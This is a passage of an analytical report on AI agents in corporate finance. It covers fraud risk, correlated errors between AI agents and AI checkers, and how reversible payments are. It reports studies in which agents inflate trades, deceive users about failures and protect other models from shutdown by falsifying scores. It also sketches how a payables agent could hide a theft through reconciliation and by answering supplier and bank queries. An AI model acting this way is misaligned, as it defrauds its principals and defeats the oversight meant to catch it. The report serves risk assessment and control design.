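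*CoffeeBench* (2026), by researchers at Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA, tests more recent models in a simulated coffee market. In one experiment, agents ran two rival roasters and would lose their jobs unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. One of the agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, proposed that the roasters sell each other the same amount of coffee at an inflated price so that both could record the revenue.

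When another copy of GPT-6 Astra ran the rival, the two copies made such trades in all three runs. As the rival, Kimi K3.1 Pro also took part in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did in two. Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused, even though it had the same target. The refusals support the skeptics' view that an independent counterparty can stop a fraud.

The researchers also tested a target based on profit. Two copies of GPT-6 Astra made inflated trades in all three runs when the accounts left the purchased coffee at its inflated price, but in only one when the coffee was revalued at the end. The copies then tried to manipulate the market price used for the revaluation. With three runs per pairing, the rates are very uncertain. In a separate test, adding a sentence that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud to the instructions stopped the inflated trades.

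AI also has difficulty detecting accounting tricks like these. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) tested models on real company filings and records from US enforcement cases, and found that even strong models had limited ability to identify misleading accounts and explain how the fraud worked. Bloomberg Law's *Internal Auditors Say Companies Not Ready for AI-Enabled Fraud* (2026) reports a survey of more than 370 specialists in which fewer than 40% of audit leaders believed their companies had the right processes to detect AI-enabled fraud.

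Agents may also hide ordinary failures. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents in environments where something had gone wrong. All 11 deceived the user to some extent, such as by concealing a failure or claiming to have done something they hadn't. A finance department that gets used to dismissing such false reports as harmless software errors could overlook one that hides a theft.

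Some models report wrongdoing without being asked. Anthropic (2025) tested 14 models using Petri, a tool in which AI agents play out scenarios with the model under test. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri*, whether the models reported misconduct depended heavily on how much autonomy they had and how involved the fictional company's leaders were. Some models tried to report conduct that was explicitly harmless.

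The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes another simulation, in which Claude kept raising a safety problem after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive rejected its concerns. Claude then coached an employee on whistleblowing. These results suggest that agents could replace some of the tips companies lose when they employ fewer people. But false reports would add to reviewers' workload, and an agent willing to report an executive might not report a copy of itself.

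### How a dishonest agent differs from a dishonest clerk

The fraud examiners said that 84% of human perpetrators had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as living beyond their means (39%), having financial difficulties (29%) or being unusually close to a vendor or customer (17%). An AI agent has no personal spending or debts to raise suspicion. But these signs are less useful for detecting fraud than the 84% figure suggests, because the examiners already knew who was guilty and many honest employees also have money troubles.

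Agents can still respond to pressure. Threats of dismissal preceded the faked profits and the inflated coffee trades. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether falling revenue had a subtler effect on agents in a simulated market. Agents whose revenue was falling had 0.85 times the odds of sending misleading messages, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.28 to 2.45, so the study can't rule out a large effect in either direction.

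An agent also doesn't confide in a friend, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face posted freely on a message board. It is less clear whether an agent fears punishment. The coffee agents behaved better after an audit warning, but they may simply have taken it as an instruction. An agent that wanted to steal might respond to the same warning by hiding the theft more carefully.

Companies can also record everything an agent reads and does, and often some of its reasoning, which they can't do with an employee. The recorded reasoning isn't always a reliable guide, however. Lu and colleagues asked models to write one thought for users and another that would supposedly stay hidden. When the hidden thought favoured a harmful choice, GLM-4.5's separate reasoning also favoured it about 90% of the time, compared with about 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hidden thoughts may have been role-play,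 since the researchers asked for them.

A company can also copy an agent and give each copy an opportunity to steal. If the agent would steal 1% of the time, 500 independent trials have about a 99.3% chance of catching it at least once. But an agent that recognises the trials as tests may not steal in any of them. Investigators can rerun an agent after a suspicious payment, but it may act differently the second time. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) notes that agents' outputs aren't exactly reproducible, so the original log remains essential.

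Some old fraud controls cost less to apply to agents than to employees. Companies make employees take holidays partly because whoever covers their work may discover a fraud. In the association's study, frauds by people who refused to take holidays lasted a median of 18 months. A company can replace its payables agent with a different model for a week, without paying for anyone's holiday, and compare how the two handle the same suppliers.

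If the agent has a human accomplice, that person can still make the usual mistakes. Whoever holds the receiving account may spend too much, tell a friend or lose their nerve. They also have a reason to keep the money instead of following the agent's instructions.

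## When the checks run on the same AI models as the agents

The skeptics' calculation multiplies an agent's chances of getting past each check, so its reassuring result depends on the checks failing independently. Suppose an accounts payable agent submits a false invoice for $9,000. The company's fraud detector, its internal audit agent and its bank's payment reviewer may each check it. These have different jobs and partly different owners, but all three could run on the same AI model as the accounts payable agent, or a closely related one.

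Running the checks on the same AI model as the agents could weaken them even if only the paying agent is misaligned. An aligned detector may have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the forgery, or may judge the forgery too leniently because it resembles the detector's own writing. A misaligned detector could deliberately let the payment through.

### What a second check adds

Suppose two checks each miss a fraud with probability *p*, and their misses have correlation *r*. A correlation of 0 means that the misses are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that both checks always miss the same frauds. The chance that both miss is:

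joint miss = *p*² + *r*·*p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that both checks miss a fraud if their errors are independent. The second is the extra probability that comes from missing the same things. If each check misses 10% of false invoices, two independent checks let 1% through. With *r* = 0.5, they let through 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. With *r* = 1, they let through 10%, because the second check catches nothing the first missed.

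*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI auditors. It uses a further formula from survey sampling, by which the averaged judgement of *n* auditors is worth that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At *r* = 0.5, ten auditors are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises the figure above two.

A company might instead stop a payment if any one check flags it. Whether extra copies help then depends on why their misses coincide. Ghanem and Al-Bander work through a case in which each copy misses 10% of frauds (*p*) and the correlation between misses (*r*) is about 0.44. If the misses are correlated because no copy can detect certain frauds, nine copies together still miss about 4.6% of frauds. If frauds simply vary in difficulty, nine copies may miss only 0.9%. Testing the checks in pairs can't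 distinguish the two cases, so a company would have to test at least three together.

These figures are averages over many frauds, but a misaligned agent could select a forgery that is more likely than average to pass. If it runs on the same model as the detector, it could examine its own forgery first and submit it only if it found nothing suspicious. This test wouldn't be perfect, because the detector may have different instructions and see other data, but it could raise the agent's chance of success well above 10%.

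### Shared blind spots

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of mistakes across models. It covers the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13%.

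The 60% measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It can't be used as *r* in the formula, because *r* depends on how often both models are wrong together. A fraud detector that either approves or holds a payment can miss a fraud only by approving it, so two such detectors that miss the same fraud always give the same answer.

A third test by Kim and colleagues is closer to office work. They had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, across 1,800 pairings, and compared a sample of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation could come from the human ratings themselves, since one odd human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

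More accurate models had more similar errors in all three datasets. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same pattern with a different measure, which subtracts the agreement that two models would reach by chance given their accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Harder questions explained little of the increase in overlap.

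This is a problem for a company that buys the best available model for every job. But both studies used models much less capable than today's best, and detecting forged invoices is quite different from answering exam questions. Neither study shows how often two current fraud detectors miss the same fraudulent payment.

An agent and an auditor that run on the same model may also be open to the same manipulation. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's example, a hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes a procurement agent suppress a warning. They expect the same instruction to work on an auditor from the same model family. A misaligned payables agent could write such a note itself, and would have an unusually good idea of which wording works.

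### Leniency toward familiar work

Goel and colleagues also tested whether models that grade answers favour models like themselves. Nine models judged answers by 39 others to 8,707 questions in a benchmark covering 14 subjects. Without an answer key, the judges had to decide from their own knowledge whether each answer was right. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the questions to measure every model's actual accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

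The scores rose with similarity for every judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that could reflect accuracy, because better models also tend to be more similar to good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a Llama model made by Meta. On the multiple-choice test, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%.

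Shared blind spots could produce much of this apparent favouritism. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues give that explanation for a similar result. They found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, sometimes by a wide margin when judge and model came from the same company. Goel and colleagues can't show that similarity causes the higher scores, because they had no way to make a model less similar without also making it less capable.

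Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement of 0.520 for GPT-4's bias toward its own writing, on a scale where zero means no bias. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models.

Leniency should matter most where a check reads prose. If a payables agent changes a supplier's bank account and writes an explanation, a detector running on the same model may accept the explanation because it would have written something similar. This problem doesn't arise when a check only compares two account numbers. A company can therefore reduce leniency by giving the detector the original documents but not the agent's explanation.

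The order of the checks can matter too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how models tend to shift toward the conclusions other agents appear to have reached. A bank's AI reviewer that sees "cleared by the customer's fraud system" on a payment may give it less scrutiny, even if the two systems run on models from rival developers. The report recommends hiding earlier verdicts from each agent until it has given its own, which takes very little effort.

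### Models that protect other models

Besides making mistakes through blind spots or leniency, a model might knowingly act against its instructions to help another, and some recent experiments tested for this. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* covers eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Without being told to, all of them took steps to protect another AI from shutdown, such as inflating its scores, disabling the shutdown setting or copying its files to another server.

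*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, describes a scenario that resembles an audit. The model had to grade another agent's financial performance from 12 months of revenue and costs. The figures showed a loss, so the company's rules required a C, which would shut the agent down. In another scenario, the model marked 20 of the agent's answers, and an average below 80% would also shut the agent down.

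Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers correct, according to Fortune (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, arguing that the other agent deserved an appeal. A company would much prefer the open refusal because it alerts someone, while a falsified score looks like a pass.

In the standard set-up, both agents came from the same model family, as they would in a company that bought one model for both jobs. The researchers gave each model a record of past games with the other agent, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Protection was strongest toward the most cooperative partners but also occurred with uncooperative ones, at rates of up to 99% in some conditions.

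Protecting an agent from shutdown is different from helping it steal, but a fraud detector in a finance department could do both by not reporting a dishonest payables agent. A report may cause the company to withdraw the agent. It is less clear whether the detector would be inclined to protect that agent, since most fraud detectors have never played a game with the systems they check.

The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the behaviour might come from a general aversion to harming other agents or from "something resembling AI solidarity". A general aversion might also lead a model to cover for a human clerk, and would be a reason for caution about any AI check. Solidarity would be more dangerous in a company where AI does both the work and the checking.

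Agents running on different models can still cooperate. In the simulated coffee market, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a different developer, joined GPT-6 Astra's inflated trades as often as a second copy of GPT-6 Astra did. Models from one supplier can also behave very differently. In Rivasseau's fictional bank, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 always deleted the evidence, while OpenAI's o3 and the two Claude models in the test never did. The order came from a human, not another AI, but the result suggests that a company can make its checks more reliable by choosing the model carefully.

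### Many firms with the same detector

So far the shared model has been a problem within one transaction. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan made a broader argument about algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their hiring example, an algorithm may be more accurate than any one firm's own judgement, so each firm has a reason to adopt it. But if every firm does, they all make the same mistakes about the same applicants, and their decisions can be worse overall than if they had used less accurate but independent judgements, even if the algorithm never suddenly fails.

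The same can be true of fraud checks. Suppose a company and its bank can both use a detector that misses 8% of frauds, and the misses of their two copies are correlated at *r* = 0.9. About 7.3% of frauds would get past both. If they used unrelated detectors that each missed 15%, only about 2.3% would. But each would reasonably choose the detector that misses 8% if it were deciding alone, and more frauds would then get past both.

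Kim and colleagues tested the hiring argument with real CVs. In their simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, that share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the gap must exist because certain applicants were weak and the models rightly ranked them low. But the simulation shows that a firm may add little variety by choosing a different model.

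Just as companies that screen applicants with the same model may all reject the same person, companies that share a fraud detector may all accept the same forged invoice. A misaligned agent that found such an invoice could reuse the method at every company with that detector, which would make it much easier to accumulate a large sum through small thefts. Skeptics can answer that a shared detector also helps the defence. Once one company discovers the method, the supplier can correct the detector for all its customers at once, whereas different detectors would each need their own correction. How much this helps depends on how soon someone discovers the fraud.

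Rules about independent checking mostly concern who employs the checker. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems covers their impartiality but not the models they use. The EU's AI Act distinguishes self-assessment from assessment by an outside body, but does not address whether the assessor's software uses the same model as the system being assessed. A UK government toolkit published in September 2026 calls for testing by people outside the AI project team. A company could follow any of these and still have an outside auditor that uses the same model as its payables agent.

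Audit regulators have started to look at the software auditors use. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the UK's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that none formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality. The US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, emphasises human supervision of generative AI output. That supervision is more useful if the supervisor knows which errors the auditor's model is likely to share with the client's.

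### How much independence other checks restore

Skeptics can reply that nobody has to check an AI with its own twin. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how much a different checker would help, using a method that engineers apply to backup equipment. It divides a checker's misses into those with a cause in common with the first system and those that occur separately. With each system missing 10% of faults overall, the second one would catch the following share of what the first had missed:

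| Second checker | Assumed share of misses with a common cause | Share of the first system's misses it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, tools and safeguards | 90% | 9.9% |
| Different version of the model, with some shared tools or safeguards | 70% | 29.0% |
| Different supplier's model and tools | 46% | 50.9% |
| Several suppliers' models plus fixed rules | 5% | 85.9% |
| Fully independent | 0% | 90.0% |

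Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the values in the middle column rather than measuring them on working audit systems, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the percentages. Their calculation also suggests that changing the software helps more than hiring an outside auditor. They assume that an external firm reports 90% of what it finds and an internal team only 60%. An external firm using the client's own AI model would find and report about 8.9% of the missed faults, while an internal team using several suppliers' models and fixed rules would find and report 51.6%. The calculation leaves out anything the human auditors discover for themselves, which could be most of an audit's value.

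Fixed rules restore nearly full independence for the frauds they cover. A three-way match will flag a duplicate invoice with a new payee however persuasive the paperwork is, because it uses no AI model that could share the agents' blind spots or be persuaded to cooperate. Fixed rules give no protection against frauds that nobody wrote a rule for. In the table's fourth row, the catch rate could fall to 50.9%, the rate for a single rival model, if the rules don't cover the fraud.

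A rule can also fail because of the data it reads. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a verification company that monitored 3,413 web addresses and excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. Among 298 pages whose content changed, 294 kept the same length, so a rule that compared only lengths would have missed nearly every change. A payables agent and a fixed rule that receive invoices through the same faulty connection may both get incomplete ones.

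Older statistical detectors, which score a payment by its amount, timing and history, should restore a good deal of independence too. They don't read the agent's explanations, so its prose can't make them more lenient. But they can still miss the same frauds as a language model if those frauds are hard for any method to spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a well-known experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. Some inputs were difficult for many of the versions, even though they shared no code. A slow fraud made up of small, ordinary payments could be similarly difficult for both statistical detectors and language models.

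The value of a rival supplier's model is harder to estimate. The 46% in the table comes from a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, which together were equivalent to about two independent votes. This implies an *r* of about 0.44 and a joint miss of 4.9%, much closer to the 5.5% in the earlier example than to the 1% that independence would give. The figure is only a rough guide because the judges were rating text, not looking for fraud.

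Using a different supplier may help even less. On the leaderboard with 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same supplier agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different suppliers, after allowing for accuracy. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore recommend that if a supplier won't disclose which model its product uses, the customer should assume that the product shares components with the system it checks.

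Reid and colleagues describe a case in which agents from different AI companies failed together. In a public experiment called AI Village, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Claude created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A fake supplier could gain credibility in the same way if one agent created its vendor record and the next treated that record as evidence that the supplier was real.

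Counterparties restore the most independence when they check their own affairs, as a supplier does when it notices that it hasn't been paid. A bank has its own money and reputation at stake, but that doesn't remove any blind spots its AI reviewer shares with the customer's agent. The bank's review adds the most when it uses information the agent could not have falsified, such as the bank's own records of the receiving account.

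Human auditors share none of the agent's software, so their errors should have little to do with the model's, although both can miss a forgery that is difficult for anyone to detect. This independence depends on auditors checking the evidence themselves, for example by phoning the supplier and inspecting the original documents. An auditor who relies on an AI summary of the file is largely repeating the model's judgement.

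## Which payments can be reversed

If a false invoice gets past every check, the company can still try to get its money back. Suppose an accounts payable agent pays $1 million to a fake supplier, into an accomplice's account. The company's chances of recovering the money depend on how the agent paid and how soon somebody notices.

Once a payment is final, the company and its bank usually need help from whoever holds the money. They can send a recall, which asks the receiving bank to return the payment. They can also ask for a freeze, which stops the account holder from spending the money but doesn't return it.

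### The same invoice by each route

The table gives the usual position for a business in the United States.

| Route | When the payment becomes final | Who can undo it or freeze the money | Grounds | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | When the dispute period ends | The company's card issuer | Unauthorised use, or nothing delivered | Usually up to 120 days |
| Bank debit, which the supplier collects | When the return deadline passes | The company's bank | The company didn't authorise it | About two banking days |
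| Bank credit transfer, which the company sends | At settlement, within about two days | The receiving bank | Certain errors, or suspected fraud | Five banking days for errors; no guaranteed right for fraud |
| Wire | Within minutes | The receiving bank, if it agrees | An unauthorised payment, or certain mistakes | While the money is still there |
| Instant payment | Within seconds | The receiving bank, if it agrees | Suspected fraud or error | While the money is still there |
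| Stablecoin | Within seconds or minutes | The issuer of the coin | Usually a request from police or a court | Until the thief swaps it for something else |
| Bitcoin or ether | Within minutes, or about an hour | An exchange, if the coins arrive there | The exchange's own rules, or a legal order | While the coins are at the exchange |

A card gives the company the most time to reverse a payment. Its card issuer can charge the payment back to the merchant's bank, which then takes the money from the merchant. The company may struggle to show that the payment was unauthorised. According to Mondaq, US consumer credit law treats a card payment as authorised if whoever made it had apparent authority, and a company that gives its agent a card has arguably granted that authority. But the card networks' rules also let a business dispute a payment on the grounds that it received nothing. The accomplice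 would also need a merchant account, and the merchant's bank would have good reason to hold a single $1 million payment to a new merchant, because the bank bears the loss if the merchant disappears.

A business has so little time to dispute a bank debit that somebody has to check the account every day. A company can avoid most of the risk by telling its bank to refuse debits from anyone not on an approved list. For credit transfers, the rules of Nacha, which governs these payments, let the sender reverse a payment made twice, for the wrong amount or to the wrong account. A payment that reached the account the agent entered doesn't obviously qualify. The company's bank can still ask for the money back, and since October 2024 the rules have expressly allowed a receiving bank to return a payment it suspects is fraudulent.

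Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code lets the company cancel a wire freely only until its bank sends the payment. Once the receiving bank has accepted it, that bank normally has to agree to a cancellation, and the payment must have been unauthorised or the result of certain mistakes, such as paying somebody who was owed nothing. A payment to a false supplier arguably qualifies, but the bank has little reason to agree if the accomplice has already emptied the account. Instant payments leave even less time, because they arrive within seconds at any hour, including the night before a public holiday.

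A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for ordinary currency, usually dollars. The largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can block tokens at a particular address, much as a bank can freeze an account. But an accomplice can swap the tokens for bitcoin or ether within minutes, and no issuer can block those. The company then has to hope the accomplice sends the coins to an exchange that will cooperate.

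### When the company is bound by a payment it never approved

The company may also try to recover its loss from its own bank. Article 4A generally binds the company to an order that passed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure, even if nobody authorised it. But the bank must prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written restrictions from the company, according to Arizona's version of the statute, *47-4A202. Authorized and verified payment orders*.

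A court decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the usual size, type and frequency of the customer's payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. But a procedure automatically counts as reasonable if the customer chose it after refusing a reasonable one and agreed in writing to be bound by any order that passed it.

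Suppose the company's bank offers to phone the treasurer about every wire above $250,000. The company declines because the calls would slow its agent down, and agrees in writing to be bound by any order sent with a particular login and code. If the agent has both, it can send $1 million to the false supplier and the company will probably bear the loss. A separate provision protects a customer that can prove the order came neither from someone it had trusted with payments nor from someone who got access through a source it controlled. That is very hard to prove when the company's own agent sent the order.

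Under the same statute, the company can instruct the bank in writing not to accept any wire above $250,000 without that phone call. If the instruction is consistent with their agreement and arrives in time for the bank to act on it, a bank that skips the call can't hold the company to the payment. The agent must not be able to change the instruction or the treasurer's phone number.

None of these refunds takes money from the accomplice. If a court makes the bank refund the company, or the merchant's bank has to cover a card chargeback because the merchant has disappeared, the victim gets its money back but the accomplice still has the $1 million. Refunds are therefore weak evidence about whether an agent could keep what it took. They do affect who has a reason to check, since a bank that seldom bears the loss has less reason to question an odd payment.

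### How much the FBI freezes

An FBI team uses a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain to ask banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 attempted thefts totaling $1.164 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* gives separate figures for transfers to accounts in the United States:

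| Destination | Incidents | Attempted theft | Frozen | Share frozen | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% | $233,000 |
| Other countries | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% | $1.02 million |

The figures for other countries are the totals minus the domestic figures. A $1 million invoice is close to the average foreign case, so a company that reported the payment in time might get about half the money frozen.

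That estimate is optimistic for a fraud that an agent is trying to hide. The team only takes cases that meet its criteria, and the victims in its figures had already noticed the theft. The frozen $679 million was only about 3% of the $20.9 billion in losses that people and businesses reported to the FBI in 2025, though this understates overall recovery because banks also return money without the FBI's help. Frozen money also isn't necessarily returned, since several victims may have claims on one account.

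The victim starts the process by asking its own bank for a recall and filing a complaint with full transaction details. The victim's bank may have to promise to cover the receiving bank's losses if the recall proves wrong. The FBI team contacts the receiving bank and, if the money has moved on, tries to freeze it at the next bank as well.

One case in the report shows how the response to one theft can protect a later victim. In March 2025, a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The account's owner was also a scam victim, and the thieves had told the owner to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The FBI got the account frozen. When a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account the next month, the receiving bank recognised the problem and contacted the city's bank, which recalled the wire.

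An agent that reuses an accomplice's account would run the same risk. It could spread the money across more accounts. The FBI says some thefts now involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts at several banks. But each account needs a holder, and each bank could notice the theft.

At a 58% freezing rate, thieves still keep 42% of what they try to take. An agent could make up for the frozen money by stealing more often, though this would increase its risk of exposure.

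### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, thieves used stolen credentials to order payments from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent the orders through SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Das and Spicer reconstructed the theft for Reuters.

The thieves sent 35 orders worth $951 million on a Thursday evening in Dhaka, just before the Bangladeshi weekend. The New York Fed rejected them because they didn't name the intermediary banks. The thieves fixed the format and sent them again, and five orders, worth $101 million in total, went through automatically. Bangladesh Bank had sent only 285 payment instructions in the previous eight months, none of them to an individual, while most of the thieves' orders were to individuals. But the orders passed the New York Fed's checks on format and authentication,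 and it usually didn't look for unusual patterns until the day after a payment.

Luck helped stop most of the remaining orders. The thieves used a bank branch on Jupiter Street in the Philippines, and Jupiter was also the name of a tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The match made the New York Fed examine the orders more closely, though the name also appeared in four of the five payments it had already made.

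The remaining $20 million payment, to Sri Lanka, had "foundation" misspelled as "fundation" in the recipient's name. According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, the error led both Deutsche Bank (an intermediary) and a Sri Lankan bank to query the payment with Bangladesh Bank. Financial Advisor reports that the Sri Lankan bank then cancelled the payment and returned the money to New York.

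| Outcome | Amount | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Never paid | $850 million | A closer review, prompted partly by the sanctions match |
| Paid and returned | $20 million | A misspelled name that other banks queried |
| Paid and partly recovered later | $15 million | Action by the Philippine authorities |
| Still missing | About $66 million | The money left the receiving accounts before anyone froze it |

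Nobody at Bangladesh Bank saw the New York Fed's questions, because the thieves had disabled the printer that normally produced payment confirmations. Staff assumed the printer had an ordinary fault. They found the fraudulent orders on Saturday afternoon, about 40 hours after the first was sent, and sent emails and a fax to New York contact points staffed only on weekdays. The New York Fed did not tell Bangladesh Bank until Monday evening, New York time, that it had alerted the other banks.

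Monday was also a public holiday in the Philippines. On Tuesday, when the receiving bank there read Bangladesh Bank's request to stop the payments, about $58 million of the $81 million had already left the accounts. Much of the money went through casinos. The thieves had opened the accounts in false names nine months earlier and left them unused until the theft.

Ten years later, about $66.4 million was still missing, according to The Daily Observer's *BB reserve heist report deferred for 97th time* (2026). Prothom Alo's *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* reports that only $68,000 of the recovered money came from the Philippine bank itself. In September 2025, a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of $81 million from that bank, but police couldn't say how long recovery would take or whether the bank had acknowledged the order, according to The Financial Express.

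The thieves got only 8.5% of what they tried to take, and banks with no connection to the victim caught the misspelling. Skeptics can cite both facts, but an AI agent would probably spell "foundation" correctly, and a patient one could avoid the other oddities that made these orders look suspicious.

### The Bybit theft

Fewer institutions can intervene after a cryptocurrency theft. On 21 February 2025, employees of the exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer of ether between two of the company's wallets. Several people had to approve it, which is a form of segregation of duties.

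The attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and altered the page that the approvers saw. The page showed the expected transfer, but the approval gave the attackers control of the wallet. They took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

The transfer didn't need a bank to accept it, and nobody could reverse it. Investigators could follow the coins because the blockchain, the shared record of transactions, is public, but the thieves moved them through many addresses and converted most of them to bitcoin, partly through services that don't use customer accounts. Two months later Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, said that about 69% of the money could still be traced, 28% could no longer be traced, and investigators had frozen less than 4%.

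Some of what the thieves took was recovered, including tokens worth about $43 million. The thieves couldn't cash these in until after a built-in delay of about eight hours, which gave the organisation behind the tokens time to recover them even though the theft had already got past every human approver.

The approvers were in much the same position as a manager who approves payments on a screen that an agent controls. Adding more approvers wouldn't have helped unless at least one had checked the transaction on a separate device. North Korea was also unusually well equipped to overcome friction, because it had experienced launderers and a government beyond the reach of foreign police. An agent acting for itself would have to find something equivalent.

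### Payment systems built for agents

Technology and payment companies are building systems that let AI agents make payments. These systems mostly address whether an agent had permission to pay. Whether a payment can be reversed still depends on the underlying payment method.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has authorised. A user can sign for one exact purchase or set limits in advance, such as printer paper costing up to $500. A payment outside the mandate is easy to detect. But if a company has signed a mandate to pay any approved supplier up to $1 million, a payment to a fake supplier that has passed approval falls within it. AP2 can work with several payment methods, and whether a payment can be reversed depends on the method. A card payment made under a mandate can be disputed in the usual ways, while a cryptocurrency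 payment generally can't be undone.

Visa and Mastercard have schemes that confirm an agent's identity and the user's authorisation when the agent pays. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce the user's limits and keep records, according to Mondaq. These payments still run on cards, so the company whose agent paid can file a chargeback. In such a dispute, a good record of authorisation helps that company if the agent exceeded its limits and helps the merchant if it didn't. Mondaq adds that following the networks' rules doesn't protect the agent's provider from a claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

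The third approach is x402, which Coinbase developed for paying in stablecoins over the web. A website sends the agent a price, the agent's wallet signs a payment, and the website supplies the service. The signature proves that somebody with the wallet's key agreed to pay, but not that a company approved the purchase. There is no chargeback, so a refund normally depends on the seller. Most x402 payments are for small digital services, and a company can limit its losses by keeping little money in the wallet.

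*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains why agents may use cryptocurrency before ordinary bank accounts. A bank has to identify its customer, screen for money laundering and settle who is liable, whereas software can control a cryptocurrency wallet without any of these steps. The payments that are hardest to reverse are therefore also the easiest for an agent to make without human help. An agent would still have to convert company money into cryptocurrency, and the company's bank or an exchange can refuse the conversion.

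A perfect record of permission doesn't establish that the company got what it paid for. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) points out that an agent with valid authority can pay an honest seller and still buy the wrong thing. It proposes keeping a payment provisional until independent checks have confirmed that the work was done and the time for appeals has passed. This would restore some of the time that instant settlement removes, but it would also make honest sellers wait for their money. The proposal comes from a company promoting its own system.

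### How long the company has

A company has a few hours to a few days to try to recover a wire or an instant payment. The FBI's process for recovering international transfers has traditionally covered those reported within 72 hours. In the Bangladesh case, more than 70% of the money that reached the Philippines had left the accounts within about four days. Card payments can be disputed for months, but a company is unlikely to pay a $1 million invoice by card.

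Few invoice frauds are discovered that quickly. The median billing scheme in the fraud examiners' study lasted 14 months, longer than any period in the first table. A single $1 million payment would attract more attention than the smaller sums in a typical scheme, but someone would still have to check it to discover the fraud.

An agent that also handles reconciliation could delay that moment considerably. Suppose it sends the wire at 10 a.m. on Monday. The bank's confirmation arrives in the mailbox the agent monitors, and the agent files it. On Tuesday it matches the payment on the bank statement to the false invoice in the ledger and marks both as settled, so the month-end report shows no unexplained items. The agent would receive the confirmations as part of its job, whereas the Bangladesh thieves had to break a printer to stop staff from seeing them.

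The agent could delay other warnings too. If it had redirected a real supplier's money instead of inventing a supplier, the supplier would eventually ask for payment. On 30-day terms that might take five or six weeks, and the agent could answer the first few reminders itself. It could also answer an email from the bank asking whether the new account was correct. With enough delay, the company might lose its right to contest the debit. Under Article 4A, that right generally ends one year after the bank notifies the customer of the payment, and a notice sent to a mailbox that the agent manages could start that year.

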